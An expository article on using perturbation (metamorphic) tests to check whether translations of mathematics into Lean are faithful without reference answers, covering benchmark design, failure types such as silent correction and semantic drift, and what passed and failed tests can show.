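# When perturbation tests can show that a translation is faithful without reference answers

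## Translation, reference answers and perturbation

A perturbation test checks a translation when no correct translation is available for comparison. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, translates both versions, and checks whether the outputs differ as expected. Software engineers developed the idea in the 1990s to test programs whose correct outputs nobody knew. Researchers have since applied it to translation between human languages and, more recently, to translating mathematics into a form that a computer can check.

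People sometimes have to decide whether to trust a translation they cannot check. Someone who cannot read Lean, a formal language in which a computer can verify proofs, may ask a language model to translate mathematics into it. A clinic may need a leaflet in a language with so few translators that none is free to read the machine's version. The problem is worse for animal calls, because there is no bilingual speaker to ask.

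A translation is *faithful* if its meaning matches that of its input, errors included. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense for mathematical reasoning, and also counts a missing output as unfaithful. Preserving errors matters because people often translate a model's reasoning into Lean to find its mistakes. If the translator corrects a faulty argument, checking the translation won't reveal the original fault.

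The obvious test is to compare the output with a *reference answer*, a translation already known to be correct. For mathematics, someone who knows both the subject and the formal language has to write or check each reference answer. Cornish and colleagues describe this as usually very reliable but slow and expensive. A cheaper method is to ask a language model whether the input and output mean the same thing. This scales well, but it isn't guaranteed to be accurate and can miss subtle errors. Both methods also tend to start from correct inputs, so neither shows what the translator does with an incorrect one.

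A perturbation test still needs a *judge* to give the verdict on an output, which can be a person, a language model, or a program that searches for proofs. But the test often gives the judge an easier question. For example, the judge may only have to check whether some Lean code contains a 16 or a 14, instead of deciding whether the code means the same as the paragraph it translates, which is hard to do reliably.

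### Autoformalisation and Lean

*Autoformalisation* is the automatic translation of mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), now usually by a language model. Each of these languages comes with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of inference. In Lean, the kernel does this checking, and who or what wrote the proof makes no difference to the result. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Gui, Yang and Shi, 2026) distinguishes translating a statement alone from the harder task of translating a statement together with its proof. To check a single reasoning step, translating the statement is enough.

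Cornish and colleagues give a simple example of such a step, about three real numbers: a > b and b > c, so a > c. Its premises are "a > b" and "b > c", and its conclusion is "a > c". The step is *valid*, which means that the conclusion follows from the premises. A valid step can have false premises, as in "1 > 2 and 2 > 3, so 1 > 3".

Logicians write the example as a, b, c : ℝ, a > b, b > c ⊢ a > c, where ℝ stands for the real numbers and the sign ⊢ separates what the step assumes from what it concludes. In Lean it looks like this:

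```
theorem transitivity :
  ∀ (a b c : ℝ) (p : a > b) (q : b > c), a > c := by sorry
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", and p and q are labels for the two assumptions. The word `sorry` marks where a proof would go. To translate a statement, an autoformaliser only has to produce the text before `sorry`.

Even in a statement this short, the translator has to make explicit some things that ordinary language leaves to the reader, especially the type of each variable. "Some number lies strictly between 1 and 2" is true of the real numbers but false of the whole numbers, so a wrong type can change whether a statement is true even when every other symbol is right. The output also has to be well-formed, or Lean will reject it and there will be nothing to prove or refute. In *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026) found models writing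 `SimpleGroup` where Lean's mathematical library has `IsSimpleGroup`, an error that stops the code from compiling.

Proving a formal statement means replacing `sorry` with a proof that the kernel accepts, and refuting it means proving its negation. The example is a statement about all real numbers a, b and c, so proving its negation takes only one counterexample, which is three numbers that satisfy the premises but not the conclusion. If the step had ended "so c > a", the numbers 3, 2 and 1 would refute it, because they satisfy both premises and 1 is not greater than 3. A counterexample also refutes a step whose conclusion fails only sometimes. "So a > c + 1" holds for 3, 2 and 1 but not for 3, 2.5 and 2.2, so a step with that conclusion is invalid.

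A *prover* is a program that searches for a proof of a statement or of its negation. It may find neither, usually because the search runs out of time, but sometimes because neither proof exists.

### The origin in software testing

A test oracle is a procedure that tells a program's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour, and for some programs there is no practical one. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, quotes Elaine Weyuker's description of programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, a technical report from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, proposed checking relations between outputs instead. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network whose links run both ways. If the program reports a distance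 of 34 from point c to point a in a large network, nobody can easily confirm that figure, but the distance from a to c must be the same, so the tester runs the program in that direction too. If the two numbers differ, the program has a fault, and the tester has found it without learning the true distance. The report's first aim was to get more use out of tests that a program had already passed. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in a review also called *Metamorphic Testing*, recall that the method's value where no oracle exists became apparent soon afterwards, although the 1998 report already describes that use as particularly interesting. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, point to earlier work that checked identities in numerical programs, and credit the 1998 report with extending the idea to relations of any kind. They use the sine function as an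 example. Few people can say whether −0.5365 is the right value for sin(12), but sin(x) = sin(π − x), so a correct program must give the same result for 12 and for π − 12.

The 2018 review defines a metamorphic relation as a *necessary* property of the target function that connects two or more inputs with their outputs. The definition applies to translation with little change. Let T be the translator under test, x an input and x′ the same input after a *perturbation*, a deliberate change whose correct effect on the output the tester knows beforehand. The test checks some relation R between T(x) and T(x′) that every faithful translator would satisfy. If a faithful translator could break R, a violation of R is not evidence of a fault. For instance, *Towards effectively testing machine translation systems from white-box perspectives* (Shao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes tests that replace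 one word in a sentence and compare the two translations. The tester must then judge how much of the translation should stay the same.

### Three effects a perturbation may have

*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) adapted metamorphic testing to language-processing models. It separates invariance tests, where the prediction should stay the same, from directional tests, where it should change in a particular way. For example, changing the place names in a review should not change a model's prediction of whether the review is favourable. Neither kind of test needs labelled data. For translation, it helps to divide the expected changes further by whether they should appear in the content of the output or in its truth.

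| Expected effect | Change to the input | Faithful output | Question for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "a > b and b > c, so a > c" becomes "whenever a > b and b > c, we have a > c" | An equivalent statement | Are the two outputs equivalent? |
| A matching change | In "a > b + 1 and b > c, so a > c", the 1 becomes a 2 | The same statement with a 2 | Does the output contain the edit? |
| A change of verdict | "so a > c" becomes "so c > a" | A false statement in place of a true one | Can a prover prove or refute each output? |

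All three have counterparts in the 1998 report. Swapping two equations in a system of linear equations does not change the solution. The report describes a faulty program that solves one such system correctly, so substituting the answer back into the equations would not reveal the fault, but reports "no solution" when two of the equations are swapped. Swapping two columns of coefficients should swap the corresponding two entries of the solution, which is a matching change. The example of a change of verdict is a program that looks up a number in a sorted list. If it finds 25 directly between 18 and 40, a search for 30 must return the code for "absent".

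Paraphrase seems the easiest case, because the tester only has to preserve meaning. Feng and colleagues wrote 60 fixed rewording rules, such as turning "if … then" into "whenever", and applied them to 185 undergraduate theorems and 244 olympiad problems, leaving all formulas untouched. A program then tried to derive each of the two Lean outputs from the other. For four OpenAI models, they report equivalent outputs in 19 to 56% of pairs, depending on the model and the problem set. Repeating an identical request gave identical output every time, so random variation does not explain the differences. Most of the failures came from code that did not compile. When both outputs compiled, they were usually equivalent, which suggests that the rewording affected whether the models produced valid Lean more than how they interpreted the mathematics. The exact rates need some caution because they are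 hard to reconcile with the paper's table, which shows both outputs compiling in only 7 to 21% of pairs for the same four models, even though the paper counts a pair as equivalent only if both compile.

The same experiment shows that it is not always simple to judge whether two translations are equivalent. One model translated "there is an infinite number" of solutions as a statement that a set is infinite. For "there exists an infinite number", it wrote out a mapping that assigns a different solution to each natural number. The two translations have the same meaning, but the program that checked for equivalence could not show this. A reported difference between outputs may therefore be due to the checking program's limits.

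When an edit to the source should produce a matching change in the translation, the judge can often just look for that change. Gui and colleagues take the proof "from 2x + 3 = 17 we get 2x = 14, so x = 7" and change the 14 to 16. A faithful Lean translation has to keep the 16, even though it is wrong. They also reverse symbols, such as replacing ≤ with ≥, and in some proofs they delete the justification for a step but keep its result. The Lean proof should then assume the result or leave it unproved. A translator that supplies the missing argument is unfaithful to its input, even if the argument is correct. On one of their two problem sets, the seven systems they tested rarely carried through an edit made inside a proof.

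The same edit can fall under more than one heading. Changing 14 to 16 also makes a valid step invalid, so a tester could ignore the digits and check only whether the resulting statement is false. This check does not work for every changed number. In the table's second row, the step is valid with either a 1 or a 2, so a prover would return "true" both times and its output would not show whether the translator had followed the edit.

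Cornish and colleagues take reasoning steps that people have checked and found valid, alter each one so that it should become invalid, and have a system translate both versions. They then test whether the prover's verdict changes. In the running example, a faithful translator turns the original into a provable statement and the version ending "so c > a" into a refutable one. If the second translation is provable, the translator has lost the error. Nobody has to compare the Lean code with the English or write out the correct Lean code. However, the tester has to know that the original step is valid and the altered one is not, and the prover has to be strong enough to settle both statements.

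## What a failed test proves and what a passed test leaves open

When the prover's verdict on a translated step is not the expected one, the tester wants to conclude that the translation is unfaithful. The reasoning that Cornish and colleagues offer for this can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. A faithful translation turns every valid step into a true formal statement and every invalid step into a false one.
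2. The tester knows which input steps are valid and which are invalid.
3. Whenever the judge gives a verdict on an output, the verdict is correct.
4. Therefore, if the verdict is "false" for a valid input or "true" for an invalid one, the translation is unfaithful.

A failed test shows that a translation is unfaithful by modus tollens. If a translation is faithful, its output is true when the input is valid and false when the input is invalid. So if the output is false for a valid input or true for an invalid one, the translation can't be faithful. For instance, a faithful translation of the step ending "so c > a" would be false, so if the prover proves the output, the output can't be a faithful translation.

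A faithful translation has the same truth value as its input, but so do many unrelated statements, so a matching truth value does not prove that a translation is faithful. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of a translator that receives "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and writes "prime" in place of "odd". The output is true and Lean will accept a proof of it, but it is a different theorem.

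A mismatch also counts against the translator only as far as the other premises hold. If the tester has mislabelled an input, a faithful translation of it will look unfaithful. Cornish and colleagues require only that a high proportion of the inputs have the validity the tester expects, so a single mismatch is strong evidence but not proof. If the translator rarely makes mistakes, mislabelled inputs could even cause most of the mismatches.

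### Four types of unfaithful translation

Cornish and colleagues distinguish four types. *No output* covers every case where the translator produces nothing usable, for instance because it runs out of its allowance of text or writes code that Lean rejects. In *error induction*, a valid input becomes a false statement. In *silent correction*, an invalid input becomes a true one. In *semantic drift*, the output has the right truth value but the wrong meaning, as with the odd and prime numbers. When there is a well-formed output, the prover's verdict narrows down the possibilities:

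| | Prover proves the output | Prover refutes the output | Prover does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid input | Faithful, or semantic drift | Error induction | Undecided |
| Invalid input | Silent correction | Faithful, or semantic drift | Undecided |

Herald, a language model trained specifically for autoformalisation, provides an example of error induction. The step it translated concerned the three roots a, b and c of x³ + 3x − 1, whose cubes add up to 3. Herald kept the condition that abc = 1 but dropped the condition that the numbers are roots, so its statement covered any three complex numbers with a product of 1. The prover refuted it with 1, −1 and −1, whose cubes add up to −1. Cornish and colleagues attribute errors like this to literal translation that ignores implicit assumptions. But if the text given to the translator never mentions the roots, the step is invalid as written,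 and a literal translation of it is faithful.

The definition of silent correction concerns only truth values, so it includes cases where the translator corrected nothing as well as cases where it fixed the error. When Cornish and colleagues changed "2 × 54 = 108" to "2 × 54 = 118", the autoformaliser StepFun fixed the error and wrote a theorem with 108 in it. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 produced examples where nothing was corrected. GPT-5.2 received a step which concluded that a line segment was 12 units long instead of 13, and produced the theorem 12 = 12. Claude Opus 4.7 received a false formula for a customer's change, which added the price to the amount paid instead of subtracting it. It made the formula both an assumption and the conclusion of the theorem, so the proof was trivial.

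*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) uses "semantic drift" more broadly, for any well-formed and often provable statement that doesn't match its source. By that definition, the theorem 12 = 12 is also drift. The narrower sense is more useful here because it covers only the errors that comparing truth values can't detect.

### Why the test is sound but not complete

A test is *sound* if it reports a fault only when there is one, and *complete* if it reports every fault there is. If the three premises hold, comparing the prover's verdict with the validity of the input is a sound test. It is not complete, and Cornish and colleagues show this with an imaginary translator:

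- if the input is valid, output ⊢ 0 = 0
- if the input is invalid, output ⊢ 0 = 1

Suppose a translator outputs 0 = 0 for every valid input and 0 = 1 for every invalid one. Neither statement has any premises, and the prover can always prove the first and refute the second, so every verdict matches the one a faithful translator would produce. The translator would therefore pass with any number of inputs and any prover, even though its output preserves only whether the input was valid. It gives the same output for a valid step about inequalities as for Pythagoras' theorem.

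Nobody could build this translator for mathematics in general, because it would have to decide whether every step it received was valid. The example shows that the right truth value is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Testing more inputs of the same kind would not expose the translator, but editing a number in the input and looking for it in the output would, because the translator does not copy numbers. Practical translators can pass and still be wrong for more ordinary reasons, such as consistently replacing one concept with another.

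The test can also miss faults when the prover is weak. If the prover finds neither a proof nor a refutation, the tester has no verdict to compare with the input, and any fault in that translation goes unreported. A weak prover does not cause false alarms, however, so Cornish and colleagues present their overall score as a lower bound on how often a translator is unfaithful. A high score is good evidence of unfaithfulness, while a low one could come from a faithful translator, a weak prover or a translator that drifts. They recommend using the benchmark as one diagnostic among several and not as a certificate of reliability.

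### How changing 45 to 51 exposed a wrong type

The main example in *FaithformBench* shows how a translation can keep the edited number and still fail the test. In the original step, the premise is that x is a real number with 3^x = 5, and the conclusion is that 3^(x+2) = 45. This is valid because 3^(x+2) = 9 × 3^x = 9 × 5. The edit replaces 45 with 51. The edited step is invalid because a real number, about 1.465, satisfies the premise, and for that number 3^(x+2) is 45, not 51.

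Kimina, another specialised autoformaliser, translated the edited step like this (the proof is omitted):

```
theorem my_favorite_theorem (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) :
  3^(x + 2) = 51 := by sorry
```

The translation contains the 51, so a tester who only looked for the edited number would find nothing wrong. The error is in the type of x, which is now ℕ, the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, because the powers of 3 start at 1, 3 and 9 and keep increasing.

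The theorem is about every natural number x for which 3^x = 5. No such number exists, so the theorem has no counterexample. It is therefore true, and would be true with any other number in place of 51. Logicians call this principle *ex falso quodlibet*, "from a falsehood, anything follows". The prover used it directly by deriving a contradiction from the premise and then the conclusion from the contradiction. The translation had turned an invalid input into a true statement, which by definition is silent correction. The mismatch shows that the translation is unfaithful, but someone has to read the Lean code to find that the error is the ℕ.

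Kimina gave x the correct type in the original step, with 45. If it had written ℕ there too, the prover would also have proved that output, because a contradictory premise implies 45 as well as 51, and the test would have reported no fault. The same wrong type is semantic drift when the input is valid and silent correction when it is invalid. A tester who used only valid steps could never find the wrong type from the verdict.

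A test can also look for contradictory premises directly. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) check whether a step's premises can all be true together before checking whether the conclusion follows, and they do not count a contradictory set as support. If the premises of the input are consistent, this check would catch Kimina's theorem about 3^x. It would also catch Kimina's translation of the false equation "1000 − 2 = 686", to which the model had added assumptions that contradict each other. But it would not catch every wrong choice of type. Qwen Plus translated a wrong factorisation, 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)), with n as a natural number. Lean rounds down when dividing natural numbers, so both sides are 0 and the equation is true without any contradiction.

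### Inputs with more than one faithful translation

The argument's first premise assumes that each step is either valid or invalid, but an ambiguous step can be valid on one reading and invalid on another. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) met this problem in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* when translating English descriptions of what a program should do into conditions a computer can check. People use "positive" for both x > 0 and x ≥ 0. The paper counts both translations as faithful, though the program may satisfy one condition and violate the other.

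The same thing happens in mathematics with "n is a natural number, so n ≥ 1". The step is valid if the natural numbers start at 1. Lean's ℕ starts at 0, so a translation that uses ℕ is false, with 0 as the counterexample. If the tester had listed the step as valid, the test would report error induction, even though the translator had no way to tell from the text which convention to follow. The test is therefore unsound for ambiguous inputs.

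Mohammad and Sheikh build the variety of acceptable translations into their definition of faithfulness. They imagine a probability distribution D over the formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept as translations of a text. A translation F is ε-faithful if a statement I drawn from D is provably equivalent to F with probability at least 1 − ε:

Pr[T ⊢ F ↔ I] ≥ 1 − ε

Here T is the background theory, in their case Lean 4 with its mathematical library. This works well when the acceptable translations differ only in notation. But if mathematicians divide evenly between two non-equivalent readings, each translation matches only half of the distribution, so neither is ε-faithful for any ε below one half, although Liu and colleagues would call both faithful.

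A perturbation test can avoid settling this disagreement by using only steps that are valid on every acceptable reading, and edits that make them invalid on every acceptable reading. The first premise then holds whichever reading the translator chooses. Liu and colleagues instead ask the programmer. Their tool, Monty, keeps the best candidate condition that the program satisfies in testing and the best one that it violates, then shows the programmer a concrete case where the two differ. They don't assume that the programmer meant the condition the program satisfies, because doing so would hide the bugs that the condition was supposed to find.

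Some texts have no faithful translation. In an example from Bastounis and colleagues, n is the least natural number for which x₁ + x₂ = n has no solution in natural numbers, r is 1/(n + 1), and the claim is that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. But x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n, so no such least number exists and r is undefined. Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes r equal to 1, and Lean accepts a proof of the claim.

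Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a faithful translator must refuse such a text, whereas Cornish and colleagues count every missing output as unfaithful. The two positions conflict only over inputs that have no definite meaning, which a tester can leave out. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every definition in a broad family like this one, whether the number exists. This limits any translator that must handle all inputs, but it matters less for a tester, who chooses the inputs and needs to know the answer only for those.

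### Wrong reasons for a conclusion that follows

A step can also give a bad reason for a conclusion that does follow from its premises. Bastounis and colleagues use the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every real x ≥ −1, which is true because the polynomial equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). Their deliberately wrong proof factorises it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are nonnegative. They gave this proof to GPT-6 Astra Ultra and asked for the argument in Lean code that compiles. The model worked out the correct factorisation and returned a correct proof.

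This is unfaithful as a translation of the proof, because the mistake has disappeared. But if the task is only to translate the step "x ≥ −1, so x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0", a faithful output must be true, because the conclusion follows from the premise whatever reason the author gave. A tester who labelled the step invalid because of the bad factorisation would wrongly accuse the translator of silently correcting an error.

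Cornish and colleagues guard against this mistake in their instructions to the language models that check their edits. The models must mark an edit as ineffective if the edited step reaches a correct result by incorrect reasoning. Ansari and Liza likewise test only whether a conclusion follows, not whether the author named the right rule of inference.

A step's reason and its conclusion can be hard to tell apart. The wrong proof contains the line "p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² ≥ 0", where p(x) is the polynomial. A faithful translation is true if the conclusion is only that p(x) ≥ 0, but false if the conclusion includes the equation, because when x is 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. The tester has to decide which claims belong to the conclusion before labelling the step. To catch bad factorisations, the tester can make the equation a separate step.

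### What happened when people checked the verdicts

Ansari and Liza's study shows why a check can fail or pass, although it did not use perturbations. It used P-FOLIO, a dataset of logic problems for which people wrote their reasoning in English and cited the premises behind each step. A language model, o3-mini, translated each step's conclusion into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "and", "not", "all" and "some". The solver Z3 then checked whether the formula followed from the formal versions of the cited premises. Z3 checked 1,305 steps, of which 1,075 passed and 230 failed.

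If all the human-written steps had been valid and all the formal premises correct, every failure would have been a translation error. In fact, 191 of the 230 conclusions did follow once Z3 could use all the problem's premises, which suggests that the writers had mostly cited too few. Ansari and Liza examined the other 39 by hand and attributed 21 to mistakes in the human reasoning, 11 to the translation and 7 to errors in the dataset's own formal premises. In one of the 21, under the premise, a Harry Styles song could not be both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The writer concluded that it was neither, which doesn't follow, so a faithful translation should fail the check. A tester without reliable knowledge of which inputs are valid would have blamed the translation for the writer's mistake.

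To see how far a pass can be trusted, Ansari and Liza compared the formulas with the English in a random sample of 50 of the 1,075 passing steps. They judged 46 of the translations faithful (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 81.2 to 96.8%), so plausibly about 3 to 19% of all the passing translations are unfaithful. The figure may not carry over to Lean, because o3-mini had a more limited task. It translated only the conclusions, using names and properties already in the dataset's formulas, and it could leave a step blank if these were not enough.

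Three of the four unfaithful translations were stronger than the original claim. One turned an inclusive "or" into "one or the other but not both", one added a claim, and one applied a claim to more things than the English did. The fourth treated a property as the name of an individual, which may have let the step pass when it should not have.

If the formal premises are faithful, a translation that is too strong does not make its own step pass wrongly. If "A or B but not both" follows from the premises, so does "A or B". But a later step that relies on the stronger version can pass wrongly. From "A or B but not both" and A, Z3 can derive that B is false, so a later step with that conclusion would pass even though the English "A or B" does not support it.

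## Knowing what the perturbation did to the input

To compare a prover's verdict with the validity of the input, a tester must first know whether the input is valid. Cornish and colleagues rely on people for the original steps and on a language model for the altered ones.

### Where the valid steps come from

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 step-by-step solutions written by twelve language models and asked people with doctoral-level mathematics to find the first mistake in each. The problems come from the datasets GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (olympiad problems). Three people read each solution, and up to two more joined them if they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded a solution if no three of the five gave the same answer, which removed about 30% overall.

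Cornish and colleagues use the 1,179 solutions in which the annotators found no mistake. The method therefore needs human judgement but no reference translations. It also relies indirectly on reference answers of another kind, because the annotators worked more slowly and less reliably until Zheng and colleagues gave them a correct solution to each problem. Selecting the solutions with the right final answer would have taken much less work, but it would not have worked, because 51.8% of such solutions in Omni-MATH contained a mistake along the way, compared with 3.5% in GSM8K.

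GPT-5.2 then divided each solution into short statements and listed the earlier statements each one depends on. A statement and its dependencies make up one reasoning step. Of the 15,082 statements, 2,298 only introduce notation, such as "Let x = 5", so there is nothing to verify. Cornish and colleagues kept these as context and tested the other 12,784.

The human labels do not quite match these steps. The annotators read solutions divided into about seven paragraphs on average, while GPT-5.2 produced nearly thirteen statements per solution. The annotators also judged each paragraph using the problem and everything before it. The test is stricter because it requires each statement to follow from the particular premises listed with it.

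### How a missing premise can make a faithful translation look wrong

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, define the premises of a step as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. They warn that leaving out even one premise may make a correct step impossible to verify. For example, if GPT-5.2 had overlooked the premise "b > c" in the running example, the step would read "a > b, so a > c". This inference is invalid because a = 3, b = 2 and c = 4 satisfy the premise but not the conclusion. The prover would refute a faithful translation of it, and the test would wrongly report error induction.

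A missing premise can't cause a false report of silent correction. If a step is invalid, some counterexample satisfies all its premises, and it still satisfies the rest when one is missing. The invalid step therefore stays invalid, so a missing premise can only distort results for the original steps. Adding an unnecessary premise to a valid step leaves it valid.

Cornish and colleagues checked 210 statements by hand and found the dependencies correct for 100% of those from GSM8K, 94.2% from MATH, 95.6% from OlympiadBench and 96.7% from Omni-MATH. The errors included missing and redundant dependencies, but none made a step invalid. If the sample was random, finding no harmful omissions in 210 statements is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4%, or roughly 180 of the 12,784 steps.

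Premises may also be missing because GPT-5.2 was instructed not to include the problem statement among the statements. A condition given in the problem statement will be missing unless an earlier statement repeats it. This is one way the text given to Herald could have lacked the condition that a, b and c were roots.

### Making a valid step invalid

GPT-5.2 also wrote the perturbations, using a procedure adapted from *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025). Petrov and colleagues turned competition problems into false claims to see whether language models would try to prove them. One problem asked for a proof that a polynomial has a nonreal root, and they changed it to ask for a proof that all its roots are real. The model that wrote their false claims was given the original solution, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist reviewed every claim. Cornish and colleagues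 gave GPT-5.2 only the step to be altered, and people checked only a sample of the results.

GPT-5.2 had instructions to change the conclusion, keep the premises, and make the error look like something a student or a language model might write. An obvious falsehood such as 1 = 2 would reveal little about how a translator treats realistic mistakes. But subtle edits are harder to get right, especially in advanced mathematics, and the models that checked the edits rejected more of them in the harder datasets.

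In some steps, no change to the conclusion can make the step invalid. Near the end of a proof by contradiction, the premises might be that p and q have no common factor, that p is even, and that q is even. These can't all be true, so any conclusion the editor writes follows from them. Someone who checked only whether the new conclusion was false would wrongly count the edit as effective.

Definitions cause a different problem. If the formula for a customer's change defines what "change" means, the altered version is a strange definition but not a false statement. In that case, Claude Opus 4.7 may have been reasonable to treat the formula as an assumption. Cornish and colleagues also accept an edit if it would change whether later steps that depend on it are true. That makes sense for a complete solution, but their test examines one step at a time, and a mistake that only matters later does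 not make the current step invalid.

### What the audits found

Three language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus, compared the original and altered versions of all 12,784 steps. On average, they judged 97.8% of the perturbations effective. Four people then labelled a sample of 219 and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 95.9% of them. Agreement was 90.0% on GSM8K and between 95.1% and 98.6% on the other three datasets.

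These figures imply nine disagreements among the 219 edits. GPT-5.2 rejected seven edits that the person considered effective and accepted only two that the person rejected. Cornish and colleagues conclude that the true share of ineffective edits is probably below 2.2%. The human labels support this for GPT-5.2, but it was the strictest of the three models, and the paper reports no similar comparison for the other two. When Cornish and colleagues left out every perturbation judged ineffective, no score changed by more than 0.01.

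GPT-5.2 divided up the solutions, listed the dependencies, wrote the perturbations and helped to judge them, and it was also one of the eight translators under test. It could therefore approve its own mistakes, such as an edit to an equation that it had misclassified as making the equation false. A similar problem appeared in another check, where GPT-5.2 reviewed its own decisions about which statements only introduce notation and found no errors, but people who checked 200 of those decisions disagreed with 4.5% of them.

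There is no sign that GPT-5.2 was lenient towards its own perturbations, since it rejected more of them than the other two models did. The human labels are still the best evidence, because they don't depend on any model's judgments. But they can't settle whether the comparison between translators is fair. GPT-5.2 translated errors it had written itself, which might have made them easier or harder for it to preserve.

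### Edits by rule and edits by language model

Cornish and colleagues also made a second version of the benchmark with a rule-based program. It changes the last number in a step by up to half its size, swaps an arithmetic or comparison sign, or does both. For example, it did both when it turned "1000/2 = 500" into "1000 − 2 = 686". If neither change is possible, the program adds or removes the word "not", and if that fails, it puts "It is false that" in front of the statement.

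Anyone can reproduce these edits, and they do not depend on what a language model has learned about mathematics. But the program can't check whether the new statement is false. In an example from Cornish and colleagues, "17 is odd" becomes "13 is odd", which is still true. Changing the plus sign in "2 + 2 = 4" to a multiplication sign also leaves a true statement. The team therefore used the model-written edits for their main results, although the four specialised autoformalisers ranked in the same order with both kinds of edit.

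Negation is the safest of these rules. If a conclusion follows from premises that can all be true together, its negation can't follow from them. So a tester who knows that the original step is valid and its premises are consistent also knows that the negated version is invalid, as long as the negation applies only to the conclusion, and to all of it. But "It is false that 2 × 54 = 108" doesn't look much like a mistake anyone would make, so a translator might preserve it and still correct a wrong digit.

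Software engineers face a similar problem in *mutation testing*, where they put small faults into a program to see whether its tests catch them. Some of the altered programs, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, cite estimates that these make up 4% to 39% of all mutants, and note that no algorithm can identify every one. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) treats their share as negligible in practice. Because these estimates differ so much, a tester has to check the edits actually used rather than assume a rate.

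An equivalent mutant is a changed program that behaves the same as the original. No test can catch it, so it makes a good set of software tests look incomplete. In translation, if a perturbation meant to make a statement false produces "13 is odd", which is true, a faithful translation would count as a silent correction, and the translator would be wrongly blamed.

*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) found that language models took roughly 7 to 12 times as long as a rule-based tool to produce one altered program, but a much larger share of their edits met the study's criteria. The rule-based tool took about 2.4 seconds per edit but between 42 and 54 seconds for each edit that met the criteria, which means only about one in twenty was usable.

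### Looking for the edit in the output

The tester can avoid the question of validity by checking whether the translation contains the edit. This only requires knowing what changed in the text, such as the 14 that became a 16.

Gui and colleagues applied this test to translations of whole proofs. They used 244 problems from miniF2F, a collection of competition and course problems, and 500 from MATH-500, a subset of MATH, each with a proof in ordinary language. A language model marked the numbers, symbols and steps that could be edited. Fixed rules then removed unsuitable places, such as subscripts, and made the substitutions. This produced 2,637 edited inputs: 1,447 with a changed number, 869 with a changed symbol and 321 with a deleted justification. A script confirmed that each edited input differed from its original in exactly one continuous stretch of text, but no comparable check can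 confirm that an edit made a step invalid.

A language model then labelled each output as *faithful* if it carried the edit, *reverted* if it matched the original text, and *unclear* if it did neither. For example, one edited proof said "Rewrite 4 as 5²" where the original had 2². A system called ProofBridge wrote 4 = 2² in Lean, so its output counted as *reverted*.

ProofBridge and ProofFlow are designed to translate proofs. Four of the other systems are provers that Gui and colleagues prompted to translate, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is a general-purpose model. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of faithful outputs among those labelled faithful or reverted, first for miniF2F and then for MATH-500.

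| System | Number changed in the statement | Number changed in the proof | Symbol changed in the proof | Justification deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B | 82.9 / 62.4 | 7.3 / 5.2 | 3.6 / 8.1 | 42.6 / 59.7 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 75.0 / 49.1 | 5.3 / 2.9 | 8.3 / 3.1 | 18.5 / 37.8 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 66.3 / 48.1 | 8.3 / 6.4 | 7.9 / 8.5 | 25.0 / 35.2 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 58.9 / 44.6 | 10.1 / 6.6 | 2.6 / 9.2 | 37.1 / 39.5 |
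| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.8 / 14.2 | 4.1 / 6.3 | 8.3 / 4.1 | 21.4 / 36.5 |
| ProofBridge | 78.6 / 57.4 | 39.4 / 41.4 | 44.9 / 41.4 | 13.6 / 27.7 |
| ProofFlow | 52.8 / 49.3 | 32.6 / 24.4 | 27.0 / 20.2 | 28.6 / 32.9 |

For number and symbol edits inside proofs, the average is 41.8% for ProofBridge, 26.1% for ProofFlow and 6.3% for the other five systems. Every system followed number and symbol edits more often when they were in the theorem statement. Gui and colleagues think this is because the systems try to write a plausible proof of the stated theorem, and a changed number in the statement changes that theorem, while one in the proof only makes it harder to prove. Gemini 3.1 Pro restored the original in most cases even when the edit was in the statement, possibly because it remembered the problem or worked out the answer again.

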